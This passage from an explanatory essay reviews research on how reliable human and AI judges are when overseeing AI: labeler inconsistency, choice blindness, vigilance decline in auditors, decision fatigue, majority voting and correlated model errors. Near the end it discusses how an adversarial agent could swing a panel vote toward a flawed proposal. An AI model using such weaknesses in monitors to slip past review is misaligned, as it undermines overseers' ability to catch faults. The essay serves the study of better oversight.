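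If we treat every change as a reversal, 68% agreement means each answer has a 20% chance of going against the person's usual leaning. Two people with the same leanings and this much occasion noise would also agree with each other 68% of the time. So much of the disagreement between labelers could come from people who want the same thing but answer inconsistently. The tasks are too different, and the retest too small, to estimate how much.

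People are more consistent on some tasks than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test on such a short scale, but different annotators agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity (chance-corrected α of 0.373). The annotators seem to have had fairly steady standards that differed from person to person. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity ratings.

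Larger retests of preference labels are hard to find. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This would add little labeling work, but with 20 repeats and a true consistency of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. A developer could identify people who answer almost at random but could not rank the rest by consistency.

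*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes linking annotators' pay to how often they agree with their own earlier judgments. Its calculations suggest that self-agreement can reveal more about an annotator's quality than comparison with an expert, especially when opinion on the pairs is almost evenly split. This makes sense because a careful annotator may often disagree with the expert on close comparisons. However, an annotator who always picks the longer reply would also pass this check, because their choices would be perfectly consistent.

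Another option is to look for contradictions among different comparisons. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), a theoretical paper without an experiment, proposes this as a check on annotators. Annotators don't have to see the same pair twice, so they can't pass the check by remembering their earlier answers.

But the check misses many errors. Suppose each comparison goes against the person's own ranking with probability e, independently. The three answers form a cycle either when only the A–C comparison is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or when only that comparison is right, which has probability e²(1 − e), for a total of e(1 − e). Asking about the same pair twice produces a contradiction with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice as often, and takes two comparisons instead of three. At e = 20%,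 the rates are 16% for cycles and 32% for repeated pairs. Even someone who tosses a coin for every comparison will give a consistent ranking of three items 75% of the time.

Models that act as judges contradict themselves too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The most reliable, Alibaba's Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Replacing the person at a node with a model may therefore not remove occasion noise.

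### Explaining a choice one did not make

A developer who doubts a choice might ask for the reasons behind it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people's explanations follow their choices, using a method from research on choice blindness. In this research, experimenters secretly replace what a person chose and see whether the person notices. In an early study with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

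Wu's 50 participants each made 20 comparisons of AI replies. For four of these, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected as better and asked them to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), participants did not point out the swap in their written justification. One participant had chosen a reply that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

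The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected, so criticizing the reply did not count. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to any. Some justifications fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen. The page showed only one reply and no label, so participants who suspected a mistake had nothing to check the reply against.

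The experiment is good evidence that a plausible justification doesn't prove that someone made the choice for the stated reason, or made it at all. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write. But the experiment provides little evidence about the original labels. Participants had already chosen when the swap happened, and none compared the same pair again. An ordinary labelling system would have recorded their first choice correctly. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference data, and Wu's separate experiments with reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels don't supply one either.

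Choice blindness could matter more in an amplification tree, where people work from records of earlier answers. If an engineer's verdict on the tram's drainage plan is recorded wrongly, the engineer may not notice and may even defend the wrong verdict. Wu cites earlier studies in which false feedback about which face people had chosen affected their later choices, so the wrong record could also affect the engineer's next verdict.

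### Random changes and changes with a direction

One participant in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments showed both kinds of instability. He chose the safer of two bets all three times he was asked. When he priced the bets, he gave 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier one, an average of about 567, and 400 points each time for the safer one. More repetitions would make that average more precise but would not remove the contradiction between his prices and his choices, because he priced the riskier bet higher every time.

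The random part of this instability appears when the question stays the same. The changes in the three-day retest and any caused by tiredness are probably random, although *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't report whether the retest changes favored one kind of reply. The large shifts on the software requests also look random, despite the changed wording, because they cancelled out in the average. The clearest directional effect is between choosing and pricing. The reactor requests may show another, if they really were equivalent. The link between inconsistency and leniency is weaker evidence of direction, because nobody rated the same request twice.

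In an amplification tree, the size of the directional part depends on who writes the subquestions. Some effects of wording will cancel if many people phrase the subquestions in their own ways, but if one person or one trained model phrases them all the same way, the wording shifts every answer in the same direction. The form of the answer also matters. Engineers asked to choose the tram line's more serious risk may pick frequent small delays, but put a higher cost on a rare flood when they price each risk separately. The person at the node above would then get a different ranking depending on which question they asked, and asking more engineers would not resolve the conflict.

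## Do judges get worse as they tire?

Tiredness could explain some of the contradictions between one person's verdicts, but it can act in several ways. The evidence is strongest for the vigilance decrement, in which people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes, often within half an hour. People who make one decision after another may also drift towards the easy or default choice, but the most careful test of this "decision fatigue" found little or no effect near the end of a shift. Paid annotators may simply put in less effort. Crowdworkers' accuracy barely changed over weeks of simple tasks, though agreement fell sharply in one small annotation project.

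### Missing rare faults

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance in 1948. In his best-known task, people watch a clock-like device and report when its hand makes an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that his participants detected clearly fewer targets after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually begins within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

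A falling detection rate has several possible explanations. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. People may also stop looking for a while, in which case they report fewer real targets and fewer false ones.

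Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 pages of the tram design, and 20 of them contain a fault. When fresh, the engineer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound pages. When tired, the engineer catches 60% of the faults.

| State of the engineer | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound pages flagged (of 980) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Tired, with lower sensitivity | 12 | 49 | 1.9 |
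| Tired, and needs more evidence to flag a page | 12 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Tired, and skips a quarter of the pages | 12 | 37 | 2.0 |

The three tired states have the same detection rate and differ only in their false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that common vigilance tasks often produce too few false alarms to calculate this difference reliably.

Researchers have disagreed about the explanation since 1963, when one pair of experimenters found a stricter criterion and another found lower sensitivity. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows with one slightly larger disk, which made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time. Sensitivity (d′) did not change, but the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were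 rare. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review, cites the view that people become stricter because their motivation and effort change. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open problem.

The explanation matters for oversight because it affects the remedy. If an engineer's criterion has become too strict, telling them to flag doubtful pages as well could help them catch more faults. The same instruction would help much less if the engineer is skipping pages.

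### Drifting towards the default

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, in sessions separated by breaks for a snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The paper suggests that tired judges choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals took less time than favorable rulings (5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4), and their written verdicts were about half as long.

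This interpretation assumes that the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 further decisions, interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard those without a lawyer last. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but did not report whether it was as large.

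The size of the effect is also suspicious. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion, the proposed cause, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. *Impossibly hungry judges* (Lakens, 2017) argues that no plausible psychological effect is strong enough to produce the parole pattern, but accepts that implausibility alone is not a reason to dismiss data completely.

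Glöckner also simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake, but who avoids starting a case that would run into the break. Favorable rulings take longer, so this judge postpones more of them to the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of favorable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all rulings are favorable, about 13% of the cases that fit would be favorable. The simulated decline in favorable rulings was similar in shape and size to the real one.

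The simulation depends on the judge's ability to guess how long a case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say judges did not know the details in advance. Without that foresight, the simulated decline disappeared. It came back when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and allowed successive rulings to be correlated. Tiredness may have affected the judges, but we can't tell from the parole data by how much.

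Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. They collected records of 231,076 calls involving 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, as the safe option, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

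The researchers mainly compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in a nearly random order. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks.

| Comparison | Odds of choosing the usual rating | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations |
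|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) | +0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.103 to 0.020) |

The brackets contain 95% credible intervals. Andersson and colleagues summarize the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the fatigue hypothesis. This overstates the evidence, because their version of the fatigue hypothesis gave a lot of weight to enormous effects, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 even though the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points instead, a rough recalculation for urgency at the end of a shift gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of fatigue. The intervals are more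 informative, because they allow for a small effect but exclude one of 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers had designed the study to detect.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this mainly to other changes during the day, such as different types of calls and the closing of clinics, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. They also note that it is rarely obvious in advance which way fatigue should shift judgments. Tired parole judges supposedly default to refusal and tired nurses to a higher rating, so researchers can attribute many different trends to fatigue after seeing the results.

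Their study did not measure whether the nurses' ratings were right. Other studies do report worse decisions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate and relied more on shortcuts when they issued many forecasts in a day. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports an effect among bank credit officers. Software set the order of their cases, so one of the objections to the parole study does not apply. But Andersson and colleagues note that few studies in this field fixed their analysis in advance, so I give these results less weight than the nurse study.

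### Falling effort among paid annotators

The largest study of annotators found almost no decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. The study followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

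| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, though their image descriptions became slightly more repetitive. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, stricter acceptance rules did not make people more careful, but weaker workers tended to leave.

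These results may not carry over to a compulsory shift. The workers could stop whenever they were tired, and the analysis left out people who stopped before 100 tasks. It also tracked each person's whole time on the project, so it could miss a decline within each session if people recovered overnight. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) measured changes within a session as people tried to spot fake social-network profiles. Experts and crowdworkers both sped up, but only the crowdworkers tended to become less accurate, so speeding up alone is a poor sign of declining quality. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowdworkers checking political statements also spent less time on later items and made fewer searches, which could reflect fatigue, boredom or learning.

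*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change in a small project. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, a version of kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60, which means raw agreement between pairs of students fell from about 94% to 68%. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

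But tiredness is not the only possible explanation for the decline. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps, partly because they coincided with tests and deadlines. The students were supposed to work independently, but they may sometimes have conferred, since they agreed almost perfectly when they labeled a tweet within the same minute. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped conferring, and 0.65 might be the better measure of their independent agreement.

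### Lapses and drift in an amplification tree

A tired engineer who skips a page at random may miss a fault, but a colleague who checks the same page will probably notice it. If fatigue instead makes all the engineers more reluctant to flag problems, they will tend to pass the same borderline pages. Their errors are then correlated, so extra votes from other tired engineers correct fewer of them.

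Even random lapses become correlated when everyone tires at the same time. Suppose engineers each miss 10% of faults in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, and two of them check each page. If both check it in the same half of the day, they both miss 1% of faults in the morning and 9% in the afternoon, or 5% on average. If one checks it in the morning and the other in the afternoon, they both miss only 3%, even though their individual error rates are the same as before.

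In an amplification tree, a person can't combine the answers to subquestions until they arrive, so a team that works through the tram question in one day will judge the small questions first and the main question last. Any drift towards approval would then be greatest at the root, where no one at a higher node can correct it.

### Breaks, rotation and control items

Short breaks help people stay vigilant. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The best break schedule for reviewing text is less clear. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of people moderating hate speech, leaves the frequency and length of breaks to future research. Rotation can separate the two checks on a page, as in the example above, and give the root question to someone who has not spent the day on its parts.

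A developer can check whether reviewers are getting worse by inserting control items with known answers. Planted faults measure the hit rate and pages known to be sound measure false alarms, so together they can help distinguish a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) also lists repeated items as a check. Repeats don't need a known answer, so they are useful for questions near the root. If reviewers see some items early and then late in a shift, and others in the opposite order, a consistent difference between early and late judgments would reveal drift.

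Control items work best when judgments are quick. A developer needs about 100 planted faults in each half of the shift to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one, which makes the difference twice its standard error. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a workload of 600 to 800 items a day for platform moderators. If 5% of those were planted faults, one moderator would provide enough data in five to seven days, and a team of seven in one day. The Swedish nurses took about 21 calls per shift, so one nurse would need about 190 shifts at the same rate. Pooling results from many reviewers reveals a drift they share, but not which reviewers are affected.

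Planting faults to test reviewers can also change how they review. In the 1969 disk experiment, people reported more targets, both real and false, when targets were more common. Adding faults to a nearly faultless stream may therefore make reviewers more willing to flag problems. This could improve the review, but the measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate in a stream without planted faults.

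Direct evidence on people who oversee AI is scarce. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists sustained attention as an open problem for auditors who look for rare failures in a stream of AI activity. This work combines the rare targets of a vigilance experiment with judgments at least as complex as the nurses', and none of these studies tested that combination. An auditor who reads an AI agent's records all day might miss faults as often as Mackworth's participants missed signals, or might stay alert because the material is more varied.

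## When does asking more judges cancel the errors?

When a comparison has a right answer, the agreement rates above suggest that a single judge gets it wrong about 16% of the time, given the assumptions behind that figure. A developer who can't find better judges can ask three and take the majority verdict, which would reduce the error rate to about 7%. But this works only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on the question, the judges don't tend to make the same mistakes, and those who are right give the same answer. People and AI models often fail to meet these conditions.

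### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet set out the case for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, applies to an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If the voters are equally competent, vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

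Suppose three engineers vote on whether the tram's budget includes a contingency, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two engineers are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. The total is 3e² − 2e³. The same reasoning applies to larger panels.

| Error of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
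|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 16% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

Voting reduces errors most, proportionally, when the judges are already accurate. If three judges each err 1% of the time, their majority vote errs about a thirtieth as often as one judge does. Voting barely helps judges who each err 40% of the time, and it makes judges who are usually wrong err even more often.

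The size of the majority also carries information. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

and the total number of votes makes no difference, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out. At an error rate of 16%, three engineers will split two to one in 40% of cases. The majority is then right 84% of the time, no more often than one engineer working alone. When all three agree, they are right 99.3% of the time. Nearly all the errors that survive the vote come from split panels, so the person at the node above should see the count as well as the verdict.

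### Questions that most judges get wrong

Judges with an average error rate of 16% can still be wrong more often than right on some questions. Suppose they err 5% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of three judges only reduces the error rate from 16% to 13.5%. With five judges it rises to 13.7%, and as the panel grows further it passes the single judge's 16% and approaches 20%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard fifth.

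*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) works out the general case for repeated yes-or-no answers from a language model. The mathematics also applies to people if their answers to a given question are independent and equally likely to be right. As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions that a single judge answers correctly more than half the time, plus half the share that a single judge answers correctly exactly half the time.

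Liu also gives a test that needs only two judgments per question, on questions with known answers. If single judgments are right more than half the time on average, a vote of three is sure to be more accurate than one judgment when pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. In the example above, 17.2% of pairs would have one right answer and 7.4% would have none, so a vote of three must help.

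The same data can't show how accurate a much larger panel would be. Across the questions in this example, the correlation between two judges' being right is 0.36. Under Liu's bounds, an average error of 16% with that correlation is compatible with a final error anywhere from 0% to about 30%. The final error depends on how many questions a judge is more likely than not to get wrong, and a developer would need many judgments of each question to find out.

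With more than two possible answers, the right one needs more votes than any other, but not a majority. If 40% of judges give the right answer and the rest divide equally among six wrong ones, a large panel will get it right. If 45% share one wrong answer, the panel will choose that one instead. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that in this case the panel's chance of choosing the right answer falls toward zero as votes are added.

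Questions of this kind are common in some tests of AI models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment with two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Such questions exist for people too. The committees in Shi and colleagues' study usually failed on the items that Gemini had got wrong, and larger committees might well have done worse.

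People's collective judgment is better than the typical individual's on most kinds of question researchers have tried. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes an experiment with nearly 2,000 people and 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. The crowd did better than the average individual over the full set of questions, but its performance varied widely from one question to another.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

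When judges estimate a number, averaging takes the place of voting. If each estimate has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the sum of n estimates has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n, so n correlated judges reduce variance only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

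| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose engineers' estimates of the tram's cost overrun have a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging a hundred independent estimates would reduce it to 1.5 points. If the errors of any two engineers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred estimates still has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and adding a thousand more engineers would hardly change it.

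The engineers' errors can easily become modestly correlated. They may have trained at the same university, read the same consultant's summary or, in a tree, received the same mistaken answer from the node below. A mistake they all share is a bias on that one question, but across many questions such mistakes produce a correlation, because the engineers err together on some questions and not on others.

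The most famous evidence for averaging comes from a weight-judging competition at an English livestock fair in 1906. Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight, which averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses a much larger contest of this kind, in which visitors to Dutch casinos guessed the number of small objects in a giant champagne glass. It was held in three years and drew about 1.2 million guesses.

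These crowds did much worse. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 41,278, or 86% too high. In the other two years it was 19% and 32% too low. The geometric mean limits the influence of extremely high guesses; ordinary averages were between 346% and 911% too high. With so many guesses, hardly any of the error can be noise, so collecting more would not have helped.

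### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person for a second opinion is easier than asking somebody else. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that the average of one person's two guesses is more accurate than the first guess, with a larger gain when some time passes between them. The second guess can only help if its errors differ from those in the first, and a person asked twice will mostly draw on the same knowledge.

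Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, compared asking the same person twice with asking another person. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then estimate them again. Half simply gave a second estimate. The others first had to assume their original estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and work out whether it was more likely too early or too late.

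| What the first estimate was averaged with | Reduction in error | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| A second estimate after looking for reasons to be wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Averaging two estimates beats picking one at random only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. The last column shows how often that happened, which explains the gains. If the true date is 1800 and the estimates are 1810 and 1820, their average is 15 years out, the same as the average error from picking one at random. If the estimates are 1810 and 1780, their average is only five years out. Two people with independent errors, each as likely to be early as late, would land on opposite sides half the time. Different students did so only 17.6% of the time, so even different people mostly erred in the same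 direction.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, questioned how large the benefit of looking for reasons to be wrong is. The ordering of the other two methods is better supported, because the casino data show the same ordering on a far larger scale. Averaging ten guesses from one visitor improved accuracy less than averaging two guesses from different visitors, and even averaging infinitely many guesses from one visitor would have been only as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

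Some of that came from visitors' guesses improving after their first. Without this learning effect, the limit is about 1.5 people. van Dolder and van den Assem explain this limit by separating shared bias, each visitor's personal bias and the random noise in each guess. Asking one person repeatedly removes only the noise. If τ² is the variance of personal biases and σ² is now the variance of the noise alone, the limit is 1 + σ²/τ². This equals 1/ρ in the correlation formula if ρ is the correlation between two guesses by one person, setting aside shared bias. In these data, the variance of personal biases was about twice that of the noise.

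When visitors made their first two guesses several weeks apart instead of together, the correlation between the guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5, and the gain from averaging them rose from 16–18% to about 30%. However, the visitors chose their own timing, and another team's preregistered replication found no benefit from delay.

The same limit applies to HCH, where any extra votes on a subquestion come from copies of one person. If judgments of tram designs resembled guesses about casino chips, asking any number of copies would be no better than asking one and a half different engineers. If a distilled model always gives the same answer, asking a hundred copies of it adds nothing to asking one.

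### Votes among AI models

Most language models vary their answers because they choose each word partly at random, so developers often sample several answers to a question and keep the most common one. They also combine different models, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

The hope that more judges will cancel the errors is only partly justified. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models), against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the other (349 models), against 13% by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

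Models from the same developer had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Replacing a panel's weaker members with better ones may therefore lower each member's error rate but make the remaining errors harder to outvote. Shared errors also affect grading. When a model graded less accurate models, it tended to overrate them because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

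*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families were together worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges when they judged questions from three datasets about what a piece of text implies. Their majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than those of nine independent judges would have been, and having more than five judges helped little.

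In a test of Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the panel's failure to shared misconceptions, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted the worst model as much as the best, which may have contributed. To rely on the best model alone, a developer would first need a set of questions with known answers to identify it.

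Copies of one model can be even more alike. Althoubi tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on five sets of questions, changing only whether the model reasoned at length before answering. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning switched on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the rate of matching rose from 30% to 49%.

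Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of eight sampled answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. This roughly offset the harm to voting from more concentrated errors. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident in, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain majority vote.

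Changing how a model generates its answers sometimes keeps it from repeating the same errors. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied models that planned sequences of steps with software tools. On tasks where voting among a small Qwen model's plans had failed, voting on a fresh set of samples chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases, and voting on plans generated by a different method chose it in 14 of 15. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, voting chose the same wrong plan under both methods on only 5 of 22 such tasks.

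Voting can be extremely effective when errors are scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately, sampling answers from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, until one answer led every other by three votes.

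If the right move has probability p and only one rival, it wins such a race with probability p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³), the earlier formula for a majority with a lead of three. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes in the whole solution is about a thousand without voting and about 0.001 with it, and the system, which used voting, made none.

The errors were not perfectly independent. The model's answers were wrong about 10% of the time when they were longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with roughly 0.1% of the time when they were shorter. Meyerson and colleagues discarded long and badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

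The puzzle suited voting in other ways. The instructions included the full strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and each position had one correct next move, so the system could count identical answers. Someone reviewing a tram design has no set of correct moves to follow. The researchers accept that tasks requiring original ideas may be harder to divide and to vote on.

### When good answers differ

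Suppose one engineer wants to reduce the tram's flood risk with a bigger pump, another with a raised depot and a third with a different site. All three ideas may be good, but each gets one vote. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a scheme called reliability amplification for such cases. He imagined an agent that is well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, so he was concerned more with bad intent than with honest mistakes. The scheme takes three independent samples of the agent.

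1. The three discuss the decision.
2. Each proposes an action.
3. Each votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. The scheme chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If each of three agents is independently adversarial with a small probability ε, the chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 3ε, and the chance that two or more are is only about 3ε². The scheme's value therefore depends mainly on the case with one adversarial agent. In that case, a random choice among the three proposals would pick the bad one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of about ε, which is no improvement on a single agent. If the two good agents can recognise a bad proposal often enough to reduce that third to a tenth, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. When ε is 1%, that is about 0.3%, ten times the 0.03% that an ordinary majority vote of three would achieve.

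Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano gave three reasons why his scheme is harder to get right. The most basic is that the agents have to build a consensus. He imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, the bad answer looks like any other minority view, and no amount of voting can bring the failure rate below 1%.

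Consensus becomes harder still when one decision leads to another. An engineer who proposes moving the depot has a plan for what comes next. If the group moves the depot and that engineer then fails, the others may be unable to finish the job. Christiano therefore needs the agents to agree on a joint plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A panel of three is about three times as likely as a single agent to include an adversary. If the adversary is much cleverer than the others, it could swing the vote between two sound-looking proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see, which could make the panel more dangerous than a single agent. Discussing and criticising proposals also leaves the agents less time to think about the decision, so the panel may be more reliable but less capable than one agent.

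Christiano implemented the voting scheme in software but reported no experiments with it. The scheme relies on ε being small for every question. If most copies of an agent get the same question wrong, they may approve one another's bad proposals, which Christiano treated as a separate problem. A further question is whether voting can correct errors as fast as they accumulate over many levels of a tree.

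A simpler way to handle many good answers is to have judges vote on whether a given answer is acceptable. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one model write an answer and six others approve or reject it. If too few approved, the first model wrote a new answer, and the process repeated. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predicted failure rates fit a threshold of three.)

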